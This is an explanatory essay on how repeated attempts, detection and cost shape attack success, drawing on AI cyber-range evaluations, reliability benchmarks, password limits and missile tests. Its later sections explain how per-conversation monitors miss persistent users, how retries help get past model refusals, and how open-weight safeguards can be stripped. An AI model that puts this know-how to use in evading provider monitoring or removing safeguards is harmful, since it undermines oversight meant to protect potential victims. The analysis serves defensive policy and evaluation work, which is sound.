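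Ten attempts are too few to measure the jump from 30% to 60% well. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had been equally good at The Last Ones, their results would still have differed by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. The success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. If the measured rates are accurate, the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success fell from nine to four.

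Nine attempts need not be expensive, but the price varies widely between models. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, AISI paid about $85 for a 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download. One attempt with Opus costs as much as 71 with DeepSeek's model. If DeepSeek's model completed a range 4% of the time, 71 attempts would give it about a 95% chance of at least one success, but extra attempts would not help if it could never complete the range.

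These ranges were easier than most real targets worth attacking. They had no defenders trying to stop the model, and setting off a security alert carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks that someone had already given it access to.

Some sceptics think even the April results were overstated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* cites the argument that GPT-5.5 matches Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests, yet its launch did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a fair objection to treating cyber range results as forecasts of real attacks, but it is much weaker evidence that the models lack the ability, because defences may have held or few capable attackers may have tried.

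### Zero Energy

AISI responded to these results by building harder ranges. It spent five months on Zero Energy, working with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Zero Energy follows many of the practices that security experts recommend. The Last Ones had contained a weak path for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that the builders of Zero Energy planted no route, so a model had to find one they had missed.

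AISI tested three OpenAI models, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models also built and repaired their own tools and ran experiments to test their ideas, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

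GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but at 95% confidence its true success rate could be as low as 78%. Even at that rate, two independent attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success, so further retries would add little for someone attacking this network.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs, but the median run took 42.6 hours. A 24-hour limit would have stopped at least six of those runs and lowered its success rate from 100% to below 50%.

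The test conditions favoured the models. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that AISI had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with cyberattacks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up mistake gave the model a head start.

Even a small mistake like this could matter, because an accidental foothold could remove the one step that the model would have failed. Every run on the same faulty network would then benefit, so 12 successes would be no better evidence than a single success that the model could do the task without the foothold. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same foothold, the mistake can't explain why it failed and its successors succeeded. But the mistake could still have let those two models complete a task that was otherwise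 beyond all three.

### How long does rare success last?

Retries matter most when a model succeeds occasionally. They achieve nothing if it never succeeds and are hardly needed if it nearly always does. Results from AISI's cyber ranges suggest that the period between these two stages can be short.

Models went through a period of rare success on The Last Ones. No model had completed it before April 2026, when Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the same model soon completed it in 6 of 10. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 later came close to completing all 32 steps. AISI saw no such period on Zero Energy, where OpenAI's models went from no successes to 11 out of 11 in a single generation.

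AISI may have missed a brief one. It did not test every version that OpenAI trained between the two models, and Sol's failures don't prove that its success rate was zero. If Sol had 12 attempts, the rate could still have been as high as 22%.

The change can be this fast partly because a long attack succeeds only if every step does. Suppose an attack has 32 equally hard steps and the model fails each one about 13% of the time, so that it completes the whole attack in 1% of attempts. Halving the failure rate per step raises the success rate to about 11%, a second halving raises it to 34%, and a third raises it to 58%. A model that improves steadily on individual steps will therefore seem to improve suddenly at the whole attack. Gains then slow, and two more halvings raise the success rate only to 87%.

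This simple model assumes every failed step is final, so it underestimates an AI system that can go back and correct mistakes. A larger token budget gives the system more chances to do so. Someone willing to pay for long attempts may therefore reach reliable success earlier than an evaluator with a tight token limit.

Other tests show slower progress. The success rate on Irregular's FrontierCyber challenges rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra in the Easy tier, but only from 15% to 30% in the Medium tier and from 17% to 39% in the Hard tier. These are averages over many targets, so success may have jumped suddenly on some targets and not changed on others. But an attacker who picked a target at random would still be far from certain to succeed with GPT-6 Astra.

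AISI's short challenges fall somewhere in between. No model could complete any of the expert-level ones before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues found that progress on short cyber tasks came mainly because newer models could solve more of the tasks and solved them more consistently, with the largest improvements on the hardest tasks. To exclude lucky successes, the researchers counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model solved it in at least two of five attempts. That is a sensible way to measure general progress, but it leaves out the rare successes that a persistent attacker could use.

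AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test. A user attempting one of those tasks might get better results with the older model.

Cheaper models also go through a stage of rare success as they catch up. GLM-5.2 gets about as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, and The Decoder puts the gap between open models and the leading closed ones at about seven months on this range. Kimi K3, another open model, succeeded once in ten attempts at a 32-step simulated attack. By the time the best models are reliable, weaker ones that anyone can download may be just good enough to be worth running many times. AISI cautions that its comparison doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

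When models move quickly from failing a task to completing it reliably, a low success rate may give evaluators little warning. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and the next model in the series succeeded every time. The number of steps completed can give an earlier sign than the success rate. Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, but it got halfway through on average.

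## Why does an attacker need one success when a defender needs many?

In October 1984 the Provisional IRA, an armed group fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, bombed the Brighton hotel where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher was staying. The bomb killed five people but left Thatcher unhurt. According to An Phoblacht (2016), the newspaper of the republican party Sinn Féin, the IRA warned in its statement that "we only have to be lucky once – you will have to be lucky always".

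People in computer security often say that attackers need just one vulnerability, while defenders need to be perfect. Gaynor, in *The worst truism in information security*, argues that this is untrue and makes people reason badly about security. The saying holds when an attacker can keep trying and any success will do. But when an attacker has to get through many steps unnoticed, the defender needs to detect only one of them.

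### A defence that stops 99% of attempts

Suppose a defence has a 99% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it stops 100 in a row is 0.99^100, or 37%, so there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. A defender who wants a 95% chance of stopping every attempt can rely on this defence for only five attempts. To keep that 95% chance over 100 attempts, the defence would need a 99.95% chance of stopping each one, and over 1,000 attempts, 99.995%.

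An attacker can also spread the attempts across many targets. Someone who wants to extort money from a company, and doesn't care which, can attack each of 1,000 companies once. If each company would repel the attack 99.9% of the time, the attacker again has a 63% chance of at least one success. Yet each company faces a risk of only 0.1%, and could reasonably consider itself well protected.

Spreading the attempts across companies also makes them harder to notice, because each company sees at most one. Irregular notes that defenders have to distinguish real threats from failed attacks and ordinary traffic, and that thorough monitoring can cost more than attacking. Suppose a company's monitoring software examines a million events a day, one of which belongs to a real attack, and wrongly flags 0.01% of the harmless ones. The security team will get about 100 false alarms for each real one.

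The 63% figure assumes that the companies' defences fail independently, which they may not do if they all run the same software. In the extreme case, the software has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that lets the attacker into all 1,000 companies, and without that flaw the attacker gets into none. The average number of victims is still one, but the attacker's chance of any success falls from 63% to 0.1%, and any success affects every company.

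### The intruder's dilemma

In *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, Bejtlich (2009) accepts that an intruder often needs only one victim, but describes an opposite problem that he calls the intruder's dilemma. Defenders need to notice only one sign of an intruder's presence to start responding. As an intrusion spreads to more computers, someone is more likely to notice it.

Bejtlich gives no numbers, but each step of an intrusion gives the defender another chance to notice it. If an intrusion takes seven steps and the defender has an independent 20% chance of noticing each one, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of intrusions go unnoticed. Longer attacks are harder to hide. Even with a 2% chance of noticing each step, the defender would catch almost half of all intrusions as long as The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack.

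The IRA had the same problem, because one piece of luck for the police could expose its plans. After Brighton, it planned to set off 16 bombs in British tourist destinations in the summer of 1985. That June, police who were following one IRA member saw him meet Patrick Magee, who had planted the Brighton bomb. They arrested both men and three others, and found a list that led them to a bomb already hidden in a London hotel.

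The protection this gives a defender depends on what they can see. Bejtlich warns that security teams often can't control what they see, because other people own the computers. Suppose a team sees everything on a fifth of its company's networks and nothing on the rest, and each intruder stays within one network. The average chance of noticing a step is still 20%, but 80% of intrusions now go unseen, because an intruder who is missed at one step will be missed at all of them.

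The team also has to notice the intrusion in time to stop it. In the seven-step example, if alarms at the last two steps come too late, a third of intrusions succeed instead of 21%.

A 21% chance of success at each company is enough for an attacker with many targets. Someone who could otherwise carry out all seven steps would have a 95% chance of at least one undetected intrusion after trying 13 companies. The intruder's dilemma therefore protects a particular company much better than it protects companies in general.

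### Making the attacker be perfect

Gaynor sees the purpose of security as making a break-in more trouble than it is worth to the attacker, which doesn't require flawless software. Monitoring helps because it forces attackers to move more slowly and skilfully or risk being caught after a single mistake. Scrambling stored passwords helps because an attacker gains less by stealing them.

Another of Gaynor's examples is the sandbox, which confines a program so that someone who breaks into it can't reach much else without exploiting a further flaw. A sandbox slows attackers much more if each failed escape forces them to break into the program again. If breaking in and escaping each work on 5% of attempts, breaking in alone takes 20 attempts on average. The two steps together take an average of 420 attempts if every failed escape sends the attacker back to the beginning, but only 40 if the attacker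 can stay inside the program and keep trying to escape.

Gaynor warns that developers tend to overestimate how hard their protections are to get around, and recommends having people attack the system to find out. Planning for the wrong attacker is also dangerous, since defences that would stop an amateur may do little against an intelligence agency. AI makes this planning harder because it makes attempts cheaper, so an unchanged system that was too expensive to be worth attacking last year can become worth attacking this year.

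### When each argument applies

Retries favour the attacker most when nobody else can see them, as when the attacker searches a private copy of a program for flaws. They also help when one action does all the harm before anyone can respond, or when the attacker has many interchangeable targets.

The intruder's dilemma matters most when the attacker wants one particular target and has to work inside it for a long time. It matters less if the target's owners aren't watching or can't respond before the attacker has finished.

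A long cyberattack can start with a private search for a flaw, where one success in 1,000 attempts may be good enough. The attacker then uses the flaw on a live network, where a single clumsy action may give them away. An AI model that rarely succeeds could therefore help a lot with the search but get the attacker caught once they are inside.

### Succeeding every time

A business that deploys an AI agent is in much the same position as a defender. An agent that handles 99% of refunds correctly will probably get at least one of the next 100 wrong.

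*τ-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents in customer service and similar work, introduced a measure for this called pass^k. It is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks, whereas pass@k is the chance that at least one does. If a model succeeds in c of n recorded runs at a task, the estimate is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is again the number of ways to choose b things from a. Take a model that succeeds in three of ten runs. Those runs contain 45 pairs. In 24 of the pairs at least one run succeeded, so pass@2 is 53%. In only three pairs did both succeed, so pass^2 is 7%. For a single attempt the two measures are the same, and they move further apart as k grows.

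According to *Beyond pass@1* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 61% of *τ-bench*'s retail tasks on a single attempt in 2024, but succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25%. That is still well above the 2% expected if every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent. When a model's successes are concentrated on the same tasks, its chance of succeeding every time (pass^k) rises and its chance of succeeding at least once (pass@k) falls. Uneven difficulty therefore makes retrying less useful to an attacker, while helping a business that can limit the agent to the tasks it always gets right.

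Newer agents do better, but the gap is still large. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, had agents attempt 507 simulated business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times each. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent left the company's records exactly as they should be. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. Kimi K3 succeeded in 57.4% of attempts but completed only 17.6% of the tasks all 20 times.

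The widest gap Li and colleagues highlight is for Qwen3.8-27B, a small model that anyone can download. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once and 11% every time, so on 78% of them it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models on 467 tasks that involve sending requests to other software. Within five attempts, the weakest model completed 85% of the tasks at least once and the strongest 92%. The share completed in all five attempts ranged from 42% to 86%. On these tasks, the choice of model hardly matters to someone who can retry freely and recognise a success, though it matters a great deal to a business that needs the job done properly every time.

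### Too unreliable for a business, good enough for an attacker

A business and an attacker can get very different value from the same model, partly because the business has to deal with more of the consequences when the model fails. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends counting failed attempts, recovery and the effort of review in the cost of a success. A business has to pay for all of these. In about one in ten of the failures that Li and colleagues analysed, the agent had changed the company's records wrongly, sometimes while reporting that nothing was wrong. Somebody at the company has to find and reverse such a change, whereas an attacker can leave any damage for the victim to repair.

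An attacker and a business may also disagree about what counts as a failure. On the longest tasks in *APIFlow-Bench*, leaving out those that no model could complete, 77% of failed runs had put the software the agent was using into exactly the right state, but the agent then got its final report wrong, for example by leaving out a field. Nearly all of these runs came from two of the simulated environments. A business that feeds the report into another system needs it to be right, but an attacker who only wanted the change made would call the run a success.

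Wan and colleagues' long tasks also suggest that multiplying the success rates of individual parts can make an attack look harder than it is. They had each model attempt the 20 parts of a long task separately. If the parts failed independently, models would have completed about 41% of the long tasks, but they completed 74%. Part of the difference comes from the scoring, which didn't check every intermediate part. Wan and colleagues think the rest arises because a model that succeeds on the early parts of a task tends to succeed on the later ones.

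If companies decide that a model is too unreliable to use, that is weak evidence that it is safe. But an unreliable model isn't necessarily dangerous. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, GLM-5.3-Flash completed 31% of one group of tasks on all three attempts and 54% on at least one. It failed all 18 tasks in another group on every attempt, so those retries would not have helped even someone who needed only one success.

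These tests also reset everything before each attempt. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* notes that the usual formulas for pass@k and pass^k are valid only if earlier attempts don't change the outside world. A business can't count on that once its agent has sent a wrong refund, and neither can an intruder on a live network. An attacker who must stay unnoticed needs an agent that avoids conspicuous mistakes at every step, so pass^k is a better guide than pass@k to the agent's value for that part of an attack.

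### Defenders can retry too

Software developers can run AI models on their own code repeatedly, and they need only one correct report to fix a flaw. They can also run the models before release, when attackers don't have a copy of the code. But developers have to find every flaw that an attacker might find, while an attacker needs only one flaw that the developers missed.

Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, showed how lopsided the contest between attacker and defender can be long before AI could search for flaws. In *Why Information Security is Hard*, he imagines a program with a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An IRA member hoping to break into a British Army computer tests the program for 1,000 hours a year, while a tester working for the army has ten million hours a year.

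On those figures, the IRA member finds about one flaw a year and the tester about 10,000. Yet after a year there is only a 1% chance that the tester has found the IRA member's flaw. (Anderson gives 100,000 flaws and 10%, which would take ten times as much testing. The army is in trouble either way.)

The tester's difficulty comes from the number of flaws. For any single flaw, the side that searches more has a strong advantage. Suppose both sides use the same AI model, all runs are independent, and the defender makes ten times as many as the attacker. If u is the chance that the attacker misses a particular flaw, the chance that the attacker finds it and the defender doesn't is

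(1 − u) × u^10

If the defender makes ten times as many runs as the attacker, the chance that the attacker finds a flaw the defender misses is never more than 3.5%, however easy or hard the flaw is. This is because the defender almost always finds the easy flaws and the attacker rarely finds the hard ones. If both sides made the same number of runs, the maximum would be 25%.

But the small risks add up. With 100 flaws of the difficulty that most favours the attacker, the attacker would have a 97% chance of finding at least one that the defender had missed, despite the defender's tenfold advantage. Extra searching by defenders therefore helps much more in software that has few flaws to begin with. In Anderson's example, if only 100 of the million flaws were useful to an attacker, the IRA member would need ten million hours to find one instead of 1,000.

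### False reports and slow patches

Defenders also have to check the reports their searches produce. Heelan's larger search produced about 50 useless reports for each useful one. At that ratio, a developer who needs half an hour to check a report would spend about 25 hours on every real flaw. An attacker faces the same ratio but can stop at the first real flaw, while the defender has to keep checking. Anderson expected the army tester to send the software company so many reports that the company would start filtering them out. Testing each suspected flaw automatically would reduce this work, although attackers can do the same.

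Fixing a flaw takes more time, and a fix protects only the people who install it. Publishing the fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test that uses known browser flaws, so users who delay installing a fix can't assume that attackers will struggle to exploit the flaw it reveals.

Suppose 1,000 companies use a program with a newly published flaw, and each day 5% of those still unprotected install the fix. After 30 days, about 215 companies are still exposed. An attacker who needs to break into only one of them, and has a 1% chance with each, would have an 88% chance of succeeding. After 60 days, more than 95% of the companies have installed the fix, but the attacker would still have a 37% chance of getting into at least one of the remaining 46.

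Some flaws never get fixed because whoever finds them keeps quiet. Anderson gives the example of a US intelligence agency that discovers a flaw in Windows. Reporting it would protect 250 million Americans, but keeping it secret would let the agency spy on 500 million people in Europe and Japan.

### Removing a whole class of flaws

Anderson also suggests an alternative to finding flaws one at a time. If half of the serious flaws are of the same type, changing the tools that build the software might remove that half all at once.

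Mathematical proof can go further and show that a program has no flaws of a given type. Such proofs used to be extremely slow to produce, and proving the correctness of seL4, the core of one small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, that it and a partner, Theorem, had used its model Claude to write proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse). In some cases Claude first had to repair flaws it found.

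One of the proofs concerns test programs built from a library for RISC-V computer chips. It shows that no input up to a certain size can make them crash with a memory error, which happens when a program uses memory incorrectly. Within those limits, an attacker has no chance of causing such a crash, however many times they try.

Proofs also let a defender rely on a single success, as an attacker usually can. A model can fail to write a proof hundreds of times as long as it succeeds once, because a proof checker will identify the valid proof. The result holds for as long as the code stays the same, and nobody has to sort through false reports.

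The protection covers only what was proved. The RISC-V result doesn't apply to larger inputs or to programs that run several tasks at once. A proof about memory errors also can't stop an attacker from deceiving an employee or exploiting a badly configured network, so proofs help most when they cover a step that every attack must include.

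## When do cost and detection make retries impossible?

Mathematical proof can rule out some attacks. Most defences leave some chance of success, and work by making failures use up resources or by making it likely that a failure will end the effort. If 5% of attempts succeed, the actor will probably succeed before being stopped when each failure has a 1% chance of ending the effort, but probably won't when that chance is 20%.

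### Succeeding before someone or something stops you

Let d be the chance that a failed attempt ends the effort, for instance because the police arrest the actor. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p, fails and ends the effort with probability (1 − p)d, or fails but allows another attempt with probability (1 − p)(1 − d).

An actor who survives a failure is back where they started. So if S is the chance of eventually succeeding,

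S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

which gives

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

Suppose many actors make 10,000 attempts in total, each with a 5% chance of success. About 500 attempts succeed and 9,500 fail. If 1% of failures end an actor's effort (d = 1%), about 95 efforts end in failure, so 500 of the 595 finished efforts succeed, or 84%. If d is 20%, about 1,900 efforts end in failure, and only 21% of finished efforts succeed.

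| Success rate per attempt | d = 0.1% | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 99% | 96% | 83% | 56% |
| 5% | 98% | 84% | 51% | 21% |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |

If each attempt has a small chance p of succeeding and each failure has a small chance d of ending the effort, the actor has about an even chance of eventually succeeding when p and d are equal. Holding the actor's chance to 10% requires d to be about nine times p. Even modest vigilance therefore protects well when successes are very rare. An actor with a 0.1% success rate per attempt would have a 95% chance of succeeding within 3,000 attempts if nothing stopped them, but only a 9% chance in total if one failure in 100 ended the effort.

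(The formula is the same as the one for verifiers, with d in place of the false-alarm rate. An actor who has to commit to the first answer a verifier accepts is also finished after one false alarm.)

Uneven monitoring also helps the actor. Suppose a failure has a 40% chance of ending the effort at half of all organisations and no chance at the other half. An actor with a 5% success rate who picks one organisation at random and keeps trying there has a 56% chance of success, compared with 21% if every organisation had the average d of 20%.

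Defenders can also interrupt an attempt that would otherwise have worked, which lowers p itself. Tests without a security team, such as the simulated network Zero Energy, leave out both effects.

### When another attempt is worth making

An actor who cares about the consequences may give up long before anyone stops them. Let G be what a success is worth to them, c the cost of one attempt, and L what they lose if a failure gets them caught. Another attempt is worth making only if

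p × G > c + (1 − p) × d × L

Suppose a success is worth $10,000, an attempt costs $100, getting caught costs the equivalent of $20,000, and 5% of attempts succeed. The expected gain from an attempt is $500. If d, the chance of getting caught after a failed attempt, is 1%, the attempt costs $100 plus an expected loss of $190, so it is worth making. If d is 5%, the expected loss rises to $950, which is more than the expected gain, so the attempt is not worth making.

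Detection can deter people at rates well below those needed to reliably stop them. At that 5% value of d, an actor who went ahead anyway would have a 51% chance of eventually succeeding.

Deterrence depends on what the actor believes, though. With d at 5%, attempts in this example are worth making only if more than 10% of them succeed. Someone who wrongly thinks their success rate is 20% will go ahead and still have that 51% chance.

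The rule doesn't include money already spent, so if nothing changes between attempts, the answer is the same for the hundredth as for the first. Usually, though, the actor's estimate of p changes. Suppose someone in the same example, with d at 1%, starts out believing there is a 90% chance that the task has a 5% success rate and a 10% chance that it is impossible. Each failure lowers their estimate of p, and after 36 failures another attempt is no longer worth making. Some people would give up too soon, since someone with a true 5% success rate has about a 16% chance of failing 36 times in a row.

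The rule is little reassurance when L is close to zero, as it may be for someone who expects to die in an attack. The threat of punishment then has no effect, and detection helps only if it leads someone to intervene.

### How a failure closes the route

Even a failure that nobody notices can end an effort if each attempt uses up scarce material, because the supply limits the number of attempts. The gardener had a 95% chance of rooting at least one of 60 cuttings, but would have had a 46% chance with a shrub that had only 12 usable shoots. Buying more material may be possible, though a second purchase can attract attention that the first did not.

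Failures in a private workshop can go unnoticed, as those of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did, but they may still injure the person making the attempt. If a group succeeds on 5% of attempts, and each failure has a 5% chance of disabling its only skilled member, the group has a 51% chance of succeeding before that happens. A second member with the same skills, who could take over, would raise that to 76%.

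A failed attack that alerts the target may ruin the attacker's chances even if the attacker isn't caught. Suppose the target strengthens its defences after every failed attack, so that the success rate halves from 5% to 2.5%, then to 1.25%, and so on. Even with unlimited attempts, the attacker's total chance of success stays below 10%.

An attacker with many possible targets can move on to another after an alarm, unless the failure exposes their identity. Someone who makes one attempt at each of 60 targets, with a 5% chance of success each time, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failure has a 20% chance of revealing who they are and leading to their arrest, their overall chance of success falls to 21%, however many targets remain. Irregular notes that identifying an attacker is often difficult in computer security, and that public accusations may have little effect on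 some attackers. A failure that would be disastrous for an employee attacking their own company can therefore have almost no consequences for someone working from a country that won't prosecute them.

A deadline can also limit retries. If a company will fix a flaw in 20 days, an attacker who makes one attempt at a time can complete only one if each takes two weeks, but 480 if each takes an hour. With a 5% chance of success per attempt, an attacker who makes 480 attempts is practically certain to succeed.

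### Guessing passwords with and without a limit

How many times someone can guess a password depends on where the guesses are made. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), allows no more than 100 consecutive failed tries with one login method on one account. After that, the service must disable the method until the user sets it up again.

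NIST chose a limit of 100 guesses as a compromise between the chance of a correct guess and the trouble of restoring access for users who lock themselves out. Its example is a six-digit one-time code. Each guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right, so 100 guesses give the attacker one chance in 10,000. Without a limit, an attacker would need about three million guesses for a 95% chance of success, which would take 50 minutes at 1,000 guesses a second.

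Passwords that people choose are easier to guess, because many people choose the same ones and an attacker can try those first. Limiting an attacker to 100 guesses instead of millions is still weak protection for someone whose password is among the 100 most common. NIST therefore also requires services to reject commonly used passwords. Their lists only need to cover what an attacker is likely to try before reaching the limit, and NIST sees little extra benefit in much longer lists.

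The cap applies to each account separately, so an attacker who made 100 guesses at a one-time code on each of 10,000 accounts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one right. A strict cap also lets someone lock out the real user by failing on purpose. NIST lets services add measures that make this less likely.

NIST adds delays as well as a cap for fingerprints and other physical features. After five consecutive failures, the user must wait at least 30 seconds before each further try, and after 50 the service must switch the method off. The remaining 45 tries would take more than 22 minutes, which gives the owner of a stolen device some time to report it. Both limits on failures double if the system can detect fakes.

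None of these limits applies to an attacker who has stolen a service's file of password records. They can test guesses on their own computers, where nobody counts the failures and d is zero. The service's main remaining defence is to have stored the passwords in a way that makes each guess take a lot of computing power.

NIST requires services to "hash" passwords, which means storing the result of a one-way calculation instead of the password itself. An attacker has to repeat the calculation to test each guess. If it takes a thousandth of a second, one computer can try a million likely passwords in under 17 minutes. Slowing it to a full second stretches that to nearly 12 days, while a user who logs in once a day barely notices the delay. NIST recommends making the calculation as slow as is practical and slowing it further as computers get faster.

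Services must also mix a different random value into each password before hashing it. Two users with the same password then have different records, so an attacker can't test one guess against every account with a single calculation.

Slowing down each guess only multiplies the attacker's work, and a faster computer or a second one can make up for it. NIST's strongest suggestion is that the service add a further calculation that uses a secret key, and store the key separately from the password file. Without the key, an attacker can make as many guesses as they like but can't tell which one is right.

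### Eight missile launches

Failures can be visible to the whole world and still not stop anyone. In 2016 North Korea began testing the Musudan, a missile with an estimated range of 2,500 to 4,000 km. CSIS's *BM-25 Musudan (Hwasong-10)*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, lists eight launches that year:

| Date (2016) | Result |
|---|---|
| April 15 | Failed |
| April 27 | Failed |
| April 28 | Failed |
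| May 30 | Failed |
| June 21, first launch | Broke up after 150 km |
| June 21, second launch | Flew 400 km and rose above 1,000 km |
| October 9 | Failed; possibly another type of missile |
| October 19 | Failed; possibly another type of missile |

These failures were public. US Strategic Command announced the late-April failures on April 28, and the month's tests drew international condemnation, according to Arms Control Today's *North Korea Tests Land, Sea Missiles* (2016). North Korea still tried again a month later.

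Detection therefore requires someone to notice the failure and someone able and willing to end the effort. The Musudan's failures were almost certain to be noticed, but there was almost no chance that anyone would end the programme because of them, so d was close to zero. If each failure had carried a 20% chance of ending the programme, it would have had only a 33% chance of surviving the five failures before the success.

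Fear of a response affected how North Korea tested its Musudan missile. In 38 North's *A Partial Success for the Musudan* (2016), the engineer John Schilling writes that a normal flight from the launch site would have crossed another country, most likely Japan, which had warships able to shoot missiles down. North Korea instead sent the missile almost straight up. This avoided a confrontation but revealed less about the guidance system and didn't show whether a warhead would survive a normal flight.

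Schilling thought the pace of testing was a bigger problem. The launches came too quickly for engineers to work out what had gone wrong and redesign the missile, and the two in June were only hours apart. He compared the programme to tossing a coin or rolling a die until the right result came up. There was at least one exception, the new fins on the missile in the June photographs, which Schilling took to be a hurried repair based on a good guess about the earlier failures.

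Whether this counts as success by repetition depends on the goal. If North Korea wanted a propaganda victory, one good flight may have been enough. But a weapon has to work when someone needs it, and one success in eight launches is consistent with a true success rate from 0.3% to 53%. Schilling wrote that nobody, including the North Koreans, could know whether the missile was good but had been unlucky, or was a dud that had worked once by luck. He would have worried more about a slower programme, with single launches three to six months apart.

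The one success also helped other projects by showing that the engine could work in flight. North Korea was planning to use the same engine in missiles able to reach much of the United States. CSIS reports that US intelligence still listed the Musudan as deployed in 2020, with fewer than 50 launchers.

Few actors can fail in public as freely as a government can. A small group attempting something similar would probably have faced arrest after the first explosion.

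### Making failures costly or visible

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can see every attempt made through its service, so it has several ways to make retrying harder. The simplest is a rate limit. If a user can make only ten attempts a day, the 300 attempts needed for a 95% chance of success at a 1% success rate take a month instead of an afternoon. A patient user can still make all 300 attempts, so a rate limit is most useful when the opportunity is short-lived or the delay gives someone else time to notice.

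Attackers are hard to notice if the company judges each conversation separately, because a request for help with a software flaw may well come from someone trying to fix it. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and each such request is 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. After one request, the chance that the user is an attacker is 0.015%. If the evidence from each request is independent, the chance rises to 25% after 20 requests and 95% after 30. A monitor that looks at one conversation at a time would estimate 0.015% every time, but one that follows the account can treat persistence as evidence, so that d rises with each failure.

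*Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI extended its monitoring of high-risk users to take in more context, and made GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of requests from accounts OpenAI considers risky. Refusals alone are not enough, because persistence can help someone get past a model's safeguards. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, however, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

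OpenAI warns that its checks may also slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and tasks that have little to do with security. Legitimate tasks can look more like attacks when they need many attempts.

Banning an account ends the effort only if the user can't open another. If 5% of attempts succeed and each failure has a 20% chance of leading to a ban, a user has a 21% chance of succeeding before losing one account and a 95% chance before losing thirteen.

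Vetting makes it harder to get another account and ties failed attempts to a real name. OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers full access to Astra's cyber abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that the group included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, and that OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Such testers have a lot to lose from misuse, which raises L in the decision rule, and a banned organisation can't easily return under a new identity. Vetting is less effective against someone who steals an approved user's login, because the failures are then attributed to that user.

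Shared records of refused orders could also limit retries for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous organism and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. But a refused customer can try another company that doesn't know about the refusal. If 20 companies each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting a dangerous order, a customer who approached them all would have a 64% chance of finding one that accepted. If the first refusal went into a shared record that every company checked and acted on, the chance would fall to 5%. Even if each refusal had only a 50% chance of ending the search, the customer's chance of success would be about 10%.

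Shared records would help less if the companies' mistakes were not independent. If all 20 used the same screening software, they would mostly accept or refuse the same orders, and a customer would gain little by trying a second company even without a shared record. Shared records would also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly refused a scientist, every other supplier could refuse them too, so scientists would need a quick way to correct the record.

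### When the provider can't see the attempts

All the measures for AI models depend on the user's attempts passing through the provider's computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that a computer needs to run it, anyone can download a copy and run it elsewhere. The developer can't count attempts, link conversations or ban accounts on those copies. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in 2026. The news site Forkast points out that users can run the model on computers with no outside connection, and that they can quickly remove an open model's safeguards. According to The Decoder, British and American government evaluators found that Kimi K3's original safeguards did not block work on cyberattacks.

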